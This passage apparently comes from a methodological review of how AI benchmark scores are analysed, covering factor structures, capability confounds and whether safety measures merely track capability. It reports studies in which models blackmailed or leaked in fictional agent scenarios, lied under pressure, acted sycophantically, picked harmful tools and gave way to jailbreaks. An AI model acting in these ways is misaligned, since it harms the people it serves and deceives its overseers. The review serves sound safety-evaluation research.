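A simpler calculation in the thesis shows how much model size contributes to the shared dimension. The subtasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Subtracting the best logistic trend on size lowered this to 0.48 and reduced the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19, so most of the shared dimension remained. A factor that correlates with size may still be an ability, because making a model larger is one way of making it more able. Models of the same size can also differ greatly in capability because of their training, so a behavioural study that controls only for size will leave a lot of capability in the residuals, where it can be mistaken for a disposition.

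Adding size improved two standard measures that balance fit against the number of estimated quantities, but slightly worsened the comparative fit index, from 0.984 to 0.978. This decline suggests that size affects some subtasks other than through the five factors.

To compare the method with observational scaling laws, Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the models in the bottom 80% of scores on the missing subtask to predict the scores of the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. It beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the evidence that it predicts better is weak, because the difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64) and one subtask, on temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of it.

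The first three factors could be separate abilities, but they also appear in the order that difficulty factors would. The first rises early as models get larger and involves counting and simple parsing. The second rises later and involves sarcasm and causal judgement. The third appears mainly in the largest models and involves keeping track of several steps. Straightening the scores should prevent difficulty factors only if the assumed curve is right, and that curve assumes that all questions in a subtask are equally hard. The straightening formula also has no finite value for a model that scores at or below the guessing rate, as a small model easily may on a hard subtask. Kearns also settled on five factors by parallel analysis of scores that had not yet been straightened, so the bend in those scores may have inflated the count.

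### Testing rival structures

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,287 models' answers to individual questions from the same leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, mixed reasoning, multi-step "soft" reasoning and following instructions. They contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to analyse at once, so the researchers drew 400 small random sets of questions and fitted six rival factor structures to each. For pass/fail answers, one of their two estimation methods used tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the continuous abilities behind two questions correlate. This avoids the misleading 0.11 in the two-question example.

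As a control, they also shuffled the questions between benchmarks and refitted the structures. The table gives the average comparative fit index from this method.

| Structure | What it assumes | Fit with real benchmarks | Fit with shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| General factor | One ability for every question | 0.76 | same (no groups) |
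| Hierarchical | One ability per benchmark, each depending on a general ability | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | A general ability, plus an unrelated extra one for each benchmark | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the extra abilities may correlate | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The independent structure, which people implicitly assume when they read each benchmark score as a separate ability, fits by far the worst. A better fit after adding factors is not enough to show that the named abilities exist. In the shuffled column, the six groups of random questions correspond to no abilities, yet a bifactor structure built on them fits better than a general factor alone. The improvement is a little under half of the 0.08 gained with the real benchmarks.

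Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure without correlations. The correlated version fits better but was much worse at predicting held-out answers. Its chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one was 0.77, against 0.95 for the uncorrelated version. The researchers concede that bifactor analyses of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor, and that nobody knows whether the same is true for language models.

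Hardy and colleagues next divided the variance in leaderboard scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, but these do not affect the ranking of models tested on the same benchmarks. Contributors (mainly the accounts that uploaded the models) accounted for 9%, model architecture for 4%, and type of tuning for 2%. Combinations of these sources accounted for 27%, which left a residual of 15%, or 11% once the analysis included size. The 15% residual is about a quarter of the variance not due to benchmark difficulty. This is the nearest the paper comes to a figure for noise in the rankings, but the residual also includes real differences between models that share a contributor, an architecture and a type of tuning. Hardy and colleagues attribute the contributor share to differences in data, computing power and training methods that the leaderboard does not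 record, so it is not noise in the usual sense either.

In the version that included model size, size was linked to about 40% of the variance, but its benefit varied widely between benchmarks, contributors and other groupings, with a standard deviation equal to 94% of the average benefit. Some of this variation may come from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship between size and raw scores. A test near its floor will show little benefit from size until models are strong enough to start solving it. On average, models answered 12% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 49% of the mixed reasoning questions.

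Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models by their estimated general ability. The new ranking correlated with the leaderboard at 0.86, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of the new ranking. They take this as evidence that noise strongly affects the highest positions. That is only partly justified, because a model that is exceptionally good at following instructions will lose its place in a ranking by general ability even if its score contains no noise.

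Kearns's study and this one used the same leaderboard, so they do not independently confirm each other. Neither covers newer models, because the leaderboard closed in March 2025.

### Families, missing scores and release dates

Many entries on such a leaderboard are close relatives. Developers take a base model, train it further, merge it with another or compress it, and upload the result. Kearns counted 64 architectures among the 4,576 models on the leaderboard. Treating relatives as independent observations makes a pattern look far more certain than it is. If a panel contains *n* models in families of *m*, and a share ρ of the variance in each of two unrelated tests lies between families, then the correlation between the tests is about as uncertain as in a panel of

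n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

independent models. With 100 models in five families of 20 and ρ = 0.9, this is about 6. Chance correlations will typically be around 0.4 in size, not 0.1 as in a panel of 100 unrelated models. Ordinary parallel analysis treats every model as independent, so its thresholds will be too low for such a panel, and a quirk of one family can pass as a dimension. (Epoch AI's "Claudiness" may be a family resemblance of this kind.) Ilić and Gignac dealt with the problem by reducing 3,862 models to 591. Hardy and colleagues instead estimated a separate effect for each contributor.

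Filling in missing scores can distort the correlations between tests. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.50, but half the models, chosen at random, have not taken the second one. Predicting the missing scores from the first test raises the correlation to 0.63, because the new points lie exactly on the prediction line. Using the second test's average instead lowers the correlation to 0.35. Either method can create a false dimension when the gaps are not random. For example, if the same old models lack scores on every test of agents, and average scores fill the gaps, those tests will resemble each other partly because the same models have invented values on all of them. A complete score matrix, such as the one Krumdick and colleagues built, avoids the problem. Kearns dropped the 181 models with incomplete results after checking that the gaps were unrelated to size, publication date or overall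 performance. If dropping incomplete models would leave too few, researchers can hide some known scores, fill them in by the same method, and see whether the dimensions change.

When a panel spans several years, release date can produce the same pattern that capability produced in the worked example. Old benchmarks separate only older models, because recent ones all score near 100%, and new benchmarks separate only recent models, because older ones all score near zero. The second component will then contrast old tests with new ones. Changes in training practice can also affect behavioural tests. If most developers began to train against sycophancy in the same year, scores on every sycophancy test would jump at that date. The jump could look like a separate trait or like an effect of capability, depending on how many models in the panel were released before and after it. The simplest check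 is to compare models released within a few months of each other, though this leaves a smaller panel and so more chance correlations.

### How a real disposition can disappear

The opposite error is to miss a disposition that exists. Suppose a model's score on each of two honesty tests is the sum of its capability, its honest disposition and noise, while its score on a mathematics test is the sum of its capability and noise. The disposition and the three noise terms each have a variance of 1 and are independent of one another and of capability. The correlations between the tests then depend on how widely the models differ in capability.

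| Variance of capability in the panel | Correlation between the two honesty tests | Correlation of each with mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The disposition is equally large in both panels. In the first, it makes the correlation between the honesty tests only 0.02 higher than their correlation with mathematics, a gap few researchers would notice. In the second, the gap is 0.26. Dispositions are therefore hard to detect in a panel that includes both very small and very large models.

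Pooling models from different years can hide a real trade-off in a similar way. Suppose two models from one year take tests A and B. The first scores 20 on A and 40 on B, and the second scores 40 on A and 20 on B. Two models from the next year score 60 on A and 80 on B, and 80 on A and 60 on B. Within each year, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other, but across all four models the test scores correlate at +0.6.

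Using too few tests or questions adds to the difficulty. In the small sets of questions that Hardy and colleagues drew, the bifactor structure measured general ability with a typical reliability of 0.85, but the extra abilities specific to four of the benchmarks had reliabilities between 0.25 and 0.29. Longer tests would be more reliable, but what remains of a score after removing general ability is usually much noisier than the original score.

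The corrections for false structure can also remove real dispositions. If all of one company's models share a tendency to refuse, subtracting each family's average will remove it. If developers made their models more honest over the same years in which they made them more capable, subtracting the time trend will remove part of the change in honesty. Reporting results with and without each correction is safer than treating the most heavily corrected figure as the true one.

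Hardy and colleagues found a dimension that remained after such controls, a factor specific to the instruction-following benchmark. A tenfold increase in size raised general ability by 1.05 units but lowered this factor by only 0.08. Models with a chat template, the conversational format that instruction-trained models learn, were 0.22 lower on general ability but 1.82 higher on the instruction-following factor. Following instructions may be a skill as much as a disposition, but it evidently varied in a way that size did not explain. But the chat template is partly a test setting, so some of the difference may come from how the leaderboard ran the models.

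## Which safety and character measures track capability?

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety. A company can do this with any safety benchmark whose scores rise with capability. To find out which benchmarks allow it, the researchers measured how closely dozens of safety scores follow general capability, and about half had a high correlation.

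### The method

The main analysis used 26 openly available chat models. Each model's capability score was its position on the first principal component of twelve benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, logic, general knowledge and common sense. Scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers then ran the same models on each safety benchmark and computed the rank correlation between safety and capability scores. They reversed some safety scores so that a higher score always means a safer model. For example, the score on a benchmark of attacks is the share of attacks that fail.

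Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of two American college admission tests correlate at 0.815, and that the average correlation between capability benchmarks is 0.675. The threshold is a convention, and 26 models are too few to apply it confidently. A measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from about 0 to 0.69. A benchmark at the threshold could therefore be unrelated to capability, or as closely related to it as capability benchmarks are to each other.

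The table gives the main results. The intervals are calculated from the size of each correlation and the number of chat models. They are too narrow because they treat all 26 models as independent, although eight are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

| Benchmark | Meaning of a high score | Chat models | 95% interval | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.70 |
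| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Picks the truth over common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that another model rates highly | 0.79 | 0.53 to 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | −0.08 to 0.64 | 0.14 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 | −0.32 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −0.31 | −0.63 to 0.09 | −0.79 |
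| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the text does not settle the answer | −0.37 | −0.67 to 0.03 | 0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text-based games | −0.50 | −0.75 to −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.85 to −0.34 | −0.66 |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Knows little that would help to build weapons or attack computers | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.95 to −0.58 | −0.88 to −0.93 |

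The measures at the top of the table correlate strongly with the capability score. TruthfulQA correlates with it more closely than MATH does (0.62), even though MATH is one of the twelve benchmarks that make up the score. GPQA (0.78) and QuALITY (0.89), which researchers use to study how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, also correlate with it.

As a check, the researchers replaced the capability score with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. They had figures or estimates for 21 of the chat models. The strong correlations barely changed, with ETHICS staying at 0.82 and sycophancy at −0.67. Most of the weak ones moved closer to zero, such as human jailbreaks (−0.15) and ambiguous BBQ questions (−0.18), though Discrim-Eval stayed at about 0.34.

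### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

Ren and colleagues class both ETHICS and the sycophancy test as machine ethics, but their correlations with capability have opposite signs. The researchers suggest this is because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations, which is a form of knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record what a model tends to do. If so, tests of moral knowledge would probably measure capability.

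They offer this only as a point for discussion, and warn that without measurement such distinctions "should never be relied upon or taken seriously". They had found verbal arguments of this kind to be poor predictors elsewhere. For example, ANLI and the jailbreak tests are both meant to test whether a model withstands inputs designed to defeat it, but ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, has a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while the jailbreak tests correlate negatively.

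The paper's detailed results justify the warning. All five parts of ETHICS test moral knowledge, but the part on utilitarian judgements correlates with capability at 0.75 and the part on duties at only 0.39, just under the cutoff for a "low" correlation. The proposed split is also based on only three benchmarks, one of knowledge and two of conduct.

Even if the split is right, it separates safety scores that rise with capability from those that fall. It does not show which scores capability predicts. Ren and colleagues describe the correlations for the two tests of conduct as low because they are below 0.40, but they are below it only because they are negative. The correlation for sycophancy is −0.67, which means capability accounts for about 45% of the variance in the models' sycophancy ranks. Capability accounts for less of the variance, 39%, in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote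 for the better of two models' answers, yet Ren and colleagues call that correlation (0.62) high.

### Reading a negative correlation

The sign of a score's correlation with capability matters for detecting safetywashing. If stronger models are more sycophantic, a company cannot present a stronger model as progress against sycophancy. The sign does not affect whether the score contains information beyond capability, because capability predicts a model's rank on the score equally well at correlations of −0.67 and +0.67. The sceptic's single-factor formula allows negative loadings for this reason.

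WMDP is the clearest case. It is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers, and Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that wrong answers count as safety. Without the reversal, its correlations with general capability would be between +0.81 and +0.88, much like those of any other knowledge test. The researchers expected this, since the benchmark is designed to measure specific capabilities that developers may want to suppress. It is useful for checking whether a technique has removed hazardous knowledge from a model, but it doesn't measure how willing a model is to use that knowledge.

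Competence could also contribute to the sycophancy result. To repeat the answer a user prefers, a model must first work out which answer that is, and stronger models may be better at this. The correlation cannot separate this skill from a greater tendency to please among stronger models. MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so the correlation of −0.50 may depend on small differences in rank. Its interval runs from a strong relation to almost none.

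The benchmarks whose correlations with capability are closest to zero are the best candidates for measuring something else, but they may also be the noisiest. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Discrim-Eval gives some reason for doubt, because its correlation with capability ranges from −0.43 to +0.34 depending on which pair of groups is compared.

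*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed these data and found that many of the safety benchmarks not strongly tied to capability hardly correlate with one another either. The exception was three jailbreak tests, whose scores clearly correlated. This is evidence that the jailbreak scores are more than noise. However, all three tests applied different attack methods to the same 410 harmful requests, so the shared requests may explain some of the correlation.

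### Scoring and training change the result

A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on which of its questions are scored. BBQ contains pairs of questions about the same situation. When the text supplies the answer, scores correlate with capability at 0.77, because the model only has to read carefully. When the text leaves the answer open and the model should say so, the correlation is −0.37. Ren and colleagues criticize developers for reporting the first score as a measure of safety, although the benchmark's creators intended it only as a comparison for the second.

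TruthfulQA depends on the scoring in a similar way. The correlation of 0.81 is for multiple-choice questions. When models write their own answers and a judge scores only whether they are true, it falls to 0.33. A model can do well on that measure by saying that it has no comment. If the score also takes into account whether the answer is informative, the correlation rises to 0.73. (Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, correlates with accuracy at 0.96 on one common measure of error and 0.20 on another.)

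Some results also differed greatly between base and chat models. Resistance to human jailbreaks correlated with capability at −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. For harmful requests without any jailbreak, the correlations were −0.66 and −0.18. This is probably because base models have had little or no training in refusal, so the harm they do depends mainly on whether they can produce a competent answer. Chat training teaches models to refuse, but some developers do this more thoroughly than others, which weakens the link with capability. If so, the jailbreak scores of chat models partly reflect a disposition. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because chat training changes much else besides refusal.

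The correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions was 0.31 among base models but −0.37 among chat models. Sampling error would not usually produce a gap that large, but the paper compares dozens of pairs of correlations, so a few large gaps are to be expected by chance. The sycophancy correlation was almost identical in the two groups. Chat training may still have made all the models more sycophantic, but it does not seem to explain why stronger models are more sycophantic than weaker ones.

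### Can a correlated property still be separate?

A safety property may improve with capability and still be a distinct property that people have good reason to care about. A commenter made a similar objection on the researchers' forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. The commenter argued that more capable models tend to come out later, and developers may have applied more safety research to them. The correlation would then mostly reflect how the industry has developed, rather than a property of the benchmark. If developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would become positive, even though its questions had not changed. Anyone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received safety training.

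One of the researchers largely agreed, replying that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. The researcher still defended the correlations as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models improve. If a problem shrinks whenever models become more capable, ordinary commercial development will reduce it, so safety researchers should spend their limited time and money on problems that will persist.

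This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it cannot support the stronger claim in *Safetywashing* that some safety areas may be a case of the jangle fallacy. The argument holds even if honesty and capability are distinct, since a developer might sensibly give a distinct property low priority because it is improving.

A rank correlation is also not enough to support the argument about priorities. Suppose five models of increasing capability state falsehoods in 50%, 49%, 48%, 47% and 46% of their answers. Truthfulness would have a perfect rank correlation with capability, but the strongest model would still be wrong nearly half the time, and further progress at this rate would be unlikely to solve the problem soon. Another commenter made a related point about the paper's use of the term "slope", the amount by which a score rises with capability. The researcher who replied said they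 had concentrated on correlations to have a standard measure for every benchmark, and agreed that the variation in scores between models also matters.

Forecasting from a correlation is also risky, because the correlation can change as models improve. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had learned more human misconceptions, but the trend later reversed. Anyone who had applied the rule about priorities to those early models would have concluded that scale makes the problem worse. The forum post acknowledges in a footnote that correlations may change, and says it is reasonable to expect sycophancy to follow the same pattern. It adds that a benchmark highly correlated with capability may miss the cases where safety does not track capability.

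### Results on newer models

The newest models in the 2024 panel were from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5. Later studies cover more recent models, but most use different tests, so they show whether a general finding still holds but seldom whether a specific figure does. The positive relation between moral knowledge and capability appears to still hold. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that ethics benchmarks track capability benchmarks more closely than they track one another, and that their findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

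The negative relation for conduct also appeared in a test of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Safetywashing*, put models in situations that gave them a reason to lie and then asked them about the same facts neutrally. Across 27 models, the accuracy of the neutral answers correlated with training compute at 0.87. Honesty, defined as one minus the proportion of lies, correlated with compute at −0.60 (95% interval roughly −0.81 to −0.25). Part of this negative correlation may be an effect of knowledge, because the scoring does not count an answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief about the matter, so a model that knows little has fewer opportunities to lie.

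The correlation between capability and misconduct by agents weakened as more models were tested. Wang and colleagues placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and measured capability by combining GPQA scores with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among the first 21 models, avoiding such conduct correlated with capability at −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 models added later and −0.16 across all 40.

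This suggests, but does not establish, that the relation has disappeared. After rescaling the capability scores, the researchers estimate the change from −0.44 to −0.16 at 0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. They also say that their data do not show that a new generation of models is responsible. The correlation was +0.54 in the first six models they added and +0.01 in the next thirteen, which shows how much such figures vary in small groups.

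The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks may have changed from negative to positive. *Safetywashing* reported negative correlations for all three of its jailbreak tests. Using 50 forbidden requests and three jailbreak templates, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.08 among their first 21 models and +0.34 among 41 (interval +0.03 to +0.60). If the models were independent, sampling error alone would be unlikely to explain the gap between −0.31 in *Safetywashing* and +0.34. But the two studies also used different requests, templates, scoring and measures of capability. A reversal would make sense if developers had by then trained their best models most heavily against known jailbreaks. The forum commenter predicted that correlations in general would change in this way.

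The researcher who replied on the forum thought the method worked best among models made by similar techniques, or even within one family. Wang and colleagues approximated this by computing separate correlations between safety and capability for the six developers with at least four models each. The sign of the correlation varied by developer, and the average was −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Correlations based on four or five models are very unreliable, so these averages are weak evidence, but they don't suggest a strong relation between safety and capability within each company.

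Two of the agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited also show little relation to capability. In their published scores for 18 models, the rank correlation with GPQA is about 0.29 for InjecAgent, which tests how models handle hidden malicious instructions, and 0.12 for AgentHarm, which tests whether they carry out harmful tasks. The AgentHarm figure is hard to interpret because a failed attempt counts as safe, so incompetence and refusal both raise the score. The safest model on AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-8B, had the second-lowest GPQA score of the 18. The correlation may therefore be near zero even though capability affects many of the results.

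R-Judge tests whether models can spot unsafe conduct in agents' records. Its correlation with capability depended on the scoring rule, much as it had for BBQ and TruthfulQA. Across 20 models, the official score correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records correctly called harmless correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to remove skill from the test by giving each model two tools that could complete the same task, one safe and one harmful. They put the models under pressures such as a shortage of time or money. They conclude that the tendency to choose the harmful tool is largely independent of general capability. OpenAI's o3 chose it least often and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, at 79%, although both were among the leading models of the time. But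 the scores were sensitive to wording. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocuous names and kept the warnings about their consequences, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Changes of that size could reorder the models and so change the correlation between propensity and capability.

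## What remains when capability is held constant statistically?

Most of the correlations so far are between one behaviour and capability. If the sceptic is right, any two behaviours should also be unrelated among equally capable models. Few panels contain many equally capable models, so researchers usually hold capability constant statistically.

Take the five invented models again. Predicting truthfulness and steadfastness from mathematics, with the best straight line for each, leaves these residuals:

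| Model | Truthfulness residual | Steadfastness residual |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +7.0 |
| B | −4.5 | −17.5 |
| C | +5.0 | +18.0 |
| D | −0.5 | −11.5 |
| E | −1.0 | +4.0 |

Model B falls short of its prediction on both tests, and model C exceeds its prediction on both. The original scores on the two tests correlate at only 0.13, but the residuals correlate at 0.90. The correlation between residuals is the partial correlation. For tests *x* and *y* and capability *c*, it equals

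(r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

where r_xy is the correlation between the two tests, and r_xc and r_yc are their correlations with capability. The product r_xc × r_yc is the correlation that the tests would have if they shared nothing but capability, so the top line is the excess over the sceptic's prediction. The bottom line rescales that excess to the variance that capability does not explain.

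The partial correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it may appear. Mathematics scores account for 96% of the variance in truthfulness, so the partial correlation concerns only the other 4%. An error of a few points in each truthfulness score would reorder the residuals. With only five models, two unrelated tests would produce a partial correlation this strong about one time in ten.

### An imperfect capability index

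The formula treats the capability score as exact. Suppose that two behaviours each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and share nothing else. They will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and adjusting for true capability will leave a partial correlation of exactly zero. But researchers have only an index. If its reliability is 0.7, it correlates with true capability at √0.7, or 0.84, and with each behaviour at 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.67. The partial correlation is then

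(0.64 − 0.67²) / (1 − 0.67²) ≈ 0.35

Noise in the capability index alone has produced this figure. The index does not capture all of each model's capability, and the part it leaves out remains in both sets of residuals, where it looks like a shared disposition.

The table shows how the false correlation depends on the index's reliability. The last two columns give the chance that the correlation would be statistically significant in a study, meaning that unrelated tests would produce a correlation that strong less than 5% of the time.

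| Reliability of the index | False partial correlation | Significant with 20 models | Significant with 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 9% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 19% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 31% | 94% |

Here, unlike in most analyses, a larger panel makes false findings more likely, because it measures the wrong quantity more precisely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found this in simulations of social-science research. Psychologists often claim that a new measure has incremental validity, meaning that adding it to existing measures improves the prediction of an outcome. False claims of incremental validity were most frequent with large samples and moderate reliability, and their rate sometimes approached 100%.

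A benchmark can be very consistent and still be an unreliable index of capability. If two halves of a knowledge test rank models almost identically, the choice of questions hardly matters, but the test may still omit skills that affect behaviour. Agreement between different benchmarks is a better guide. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. At that correlation, the average of two benchmarks has a reliability of about 0.84 as a measure of what they share. Controlling for that average would leave a false partial correlation of 0.22 in the example.

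Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which treats capability as a latent factor behind several benchmarks and estimates the error in each. In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett (2026) found a related bias in estimates of treatment effects, and misleading uncertainty intervals. He estimates the latent trait and the effect together, so that uncertainty about the trait carries over into the estimated effect.

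Researchers with only one measure of capability can still calculate how reliable it must be for their conclusion to hold, as a PLOS blog post on Westfall and Yarkoni's paper points out. In the simplest case, capability alone explains the correlation between two tests if the reliability of the index equals r_xc × r_yc / r_xy, where r_xc and r_yc are each test's correlation with the index and r_xy is the correlation between the tests. In the example, this is 0.448/0.64, or 0.70. If the index's reliability is clearly above this threshold, the two tests must share something besides capability.

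Noise in the behavioural tests has the opposite effect, because it hides real relations between residuals. An adjusted correlation can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which measures are noisy.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang and colleagues statistically adjusted for capability across up to 22 models from nine developers. They ran R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm with the official code, as well as AgentDojo, another test of resistance to hidden instructions. Only five models have AgentDojo results, which is too few to interpret. For their capability score, they ran MMLU and GPQA themselves under the same conditions for every model, instead of using companies' published figures.

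They then compared the safety scores with three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks. The first was success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated customer. The second came from the scenarios that offer a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, and the third from the forbidden requests with jailbreak templates. For each pair, they converted the scores to ranks, predicted the ranks from capability, and correlated the residuals.

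| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records recognised | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

All rows below the first show partial correlations, and each figure is based on 19 to 21 models. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of harmless records that a model labels correctly and the share of unsafe records that it labels correctly.

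More capable models completed more retail tasks but were more likely to blackmail or leak. Among the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is still compatible with the sceptic's formula, which allows loadings of either sign. The difference may also be smaller than this estimate. The correlation for blackmail and leaking shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 in the expanded panel of 40 models, and Wang and colleagues did not run the retail tasks on the new models.

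The correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is much harder for the sceptic to explain. If capability alone linked the two tests, the correlation should be zero once capability is held constant, and chance would produce one this strong only about once in 2,000 tries. Adjusting for capability barely changes the correlation, because neither score had much relation to measured capability. Jailbreak resistance correlated with capability at only 0.08, and AgentHarm scores correlated with GPQA at about 0.12. Noise in the capability index cannot explain the result either, since the index's reliability would have to be about 0.01 for capability alone to link the two tests.

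AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with harmful requests, so they agree partly because they measure the same thing in different settings. Their agreement is evidence of a tendency to comply that measured capability does not predict. It is not evidence of general safety, and AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13 after adjusting for capability.

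Wang and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, and both tests rely on graders from OpenAI. Replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate that Google's Gemini judged lowered the correlation only to +0.67.
- AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation (−0.01 across 17 models) with refusing harmless requests that merely look dangerous, so a habit of refusing everything is an unlikely explanation.
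- With a single jailbreak template, half of the models refused every request, which left little variation to correlate. The adjusted correlation was still +0.50.
- Resampling whole developers, to allow for the resemblance between one company's models, gave an interval from +0.17 to +0.97.

A more serious weakness is that two models had no valid AgentHarm score. The correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78 whatever scores the researchers assumed for them, but the interval widened to between −0.22 and +0.90 when they assumed both models were very safe. The evidence for a link is good for models that could complete the test, but less secure for other models.

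### Small panels and null results

The same study shows how easily a small panel can suggest a trade-off that disappears in a larger one. Among the first seven models, those that recognised more harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The negative correlation would have been easy to explain, for example by supposing that models trained to be lenient about harmless conduct also become lenient about harm.

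If two tests are unrelated, about one in seven panels of seven models will still have a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The figure of +0.02 is also unstable, since removing a single developer's models can move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

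Another promising result weakened in a similar way. Across 18 models, recognising harmless records on R-Judge had an adjusted correlation of +0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Adding five new models and two that the common panel had excluded reduced it to +0.23, below the threshold of 0.30 that the researchers had set for continuing. The original figure also depended on how R-Judge was scored. The correlation became −0.46 when the score was the share of unsafe records that a model caught. A model that seldom calls anything unsafe will do well on the first score and badly on the second, so the opposite signs may reflect only how readily each model labels records unsafe.

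The weak correlations in the table are equally hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues tested only 18 models. With that sample, they had an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the true correlation was about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance if it was 0.4. They would have needed nearly 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

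None of the safety scores had a significant adjusted correlation with success on the retail tasks, but the study was too small to establish that they measure something separate from competence at those tasks. The interval for AgentHarm ran from −0.79 to +0.23, which includes a strong tendency for safer models to complete fewer tasks. Noise in the outcomes also makes correlations harder to detect. Results from the blackmail and leaking scenarios agreed only moderately with each other, and their combined score had a reliability of 0.70. A true adjusted correlation of 0.4 with that score would appear as only about 0.3, even if the other measures were perfect.

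A claim that two properties are unrelated needs its own test. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures what models leave out of medical answers, ranked five models by the intensity of their safety training and compared this ranking with one of the benchmark's scores. The rank correlation was 0.10, and only a value above 0.90 would have been significant. The paper then used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every correlation stronger than a chosen size, in this case 0.30. The data were compatible with anything from −0.79 to 0.85, so they established neither a relation nor the absence of one. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, the test would need more than 30 models to rule out correlations stronger than 0.30.

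### Models of similar capability from different developers

In Wang and colleagues' expanded panel of 41 models, three had nearly the same capability score but differed in their scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks. On a scale where 1 means never doing either, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. If such gaps were only noise, they should not depend on which company made the model.

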